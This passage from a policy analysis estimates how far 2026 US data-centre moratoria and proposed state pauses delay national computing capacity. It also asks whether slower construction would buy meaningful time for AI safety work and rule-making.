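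Suppose that all 2.3 GW in the first row was due to open in 2027. Companies expect to add 38 GW that year, so they add 2.3 GW about every 22 days, and the moratoria would put total US capacity about 22 days behind. But if a developer opens a replacement elsewhere in the same year, the total doesn't fall. If *m* is the share of delayed capacity that developers replace, then:

**Delay in days = 365 × 2.3 × (1 − m) / 38**

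With m = 0.7, the delay shrinks to about seven days. If developers replace everything the moratoria blocked, there is no delay, although the towns that passed the moratoria still have no data centre.

Nobody has measured m, but developers have strong reasons to keep it high. Morning Energy's *Election Aftershocks* (2026) estimates that chips without a working site cost $8.4 million to $14.7 million per megawatt a year, while a developer spends less than $1 million per megawatt before construction. Preparing spare sites therefore makes financial sense. An industry analyst quoted in CNA's *AI data center boom faces backlash at US ballot box* (2026) expected Ohio developers to move projects rather than abandon them. But moving takes time, because a new site may wait years for a grid connection.

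State governments could cause longer delays, because a developer can't avoid a statewide pause by moving to the next town. After the election, nine states had a governor or governor-elect who had imposed or promised a pause, and these states held 41% of planned US capacity, according to Cleanview's *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*. The actual effect would be far smaller, because most of these pauses are temporary and much of the planned capacity is speculative. Rystad Energy estimates that if the pauses lasted an extra year, the country would have 170 GW of capacity at the end of 2029 instead of 177 GW, a delay of about three months at the expected pace of building.

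### Does slower construction buy time for safety?

Developers use computing power to train models and to run the experiments that improve them. If they get that computing power later, dangerous abilities may arrive later, giving researchers more time to learn how to control models and legislators more time to write rules. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a bill based on this principle. It would pause all new data centre construction in the United States until AI safeguards are in place. Companies that want to build would therefore have a reason to support the safeguards.

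The local measures are much too weak to have this effect. A delay of one to three weeks in total capacity would probably slow AI progress by even less, since progress also comes from better algorithms. Shortages of chips and power equipment already delay many projects, and banning a building that would have stood empty for lack of chips barely reduces its developer's computing power.

The largest projects have also continued. In October developers began work on a 720 MW building in West Virginia for Anthropic, a 461 MW building at Stargate's Michigan campus and a 450 MW building in Texas for Microsoft, according to Cleanview's *Data Center Construction Just Slowed* (2026). By then 58 GW was under construction, almost as much as the 65 GW in operation. If an AI company did run short of computing capacity, it could limit its customers' use first and keep the chips it needs for training.

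Another objection is that limits push construction to places with weaker rules. This is a good objection for local harms, since a poorer town may accept pollution that a richer one refused. It matters less for catastrophic AI risk if construction stays in the United States, because laws such as California's SB 53 apply to the developer wherever its chips are. Moving construction abroad could be worse, because a foreign government might gain control over the chips or steal a model more easily, which could increase military misuse. The limits of 2026 were probably too small to drive much construction overseas, but a long national pause could.

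The time gained from a pause also helps safety only if someone uses it for safety work. Most of the governors' proposed pauses would end once new rules on issues such as power costs took effect. In Ohio, Governor-elect Amy Acton wants a moratorium until data centres use union labour, pay all their utility costs and supply their own energy. An AI developer could meet all three conditions without changing how it tests its models.
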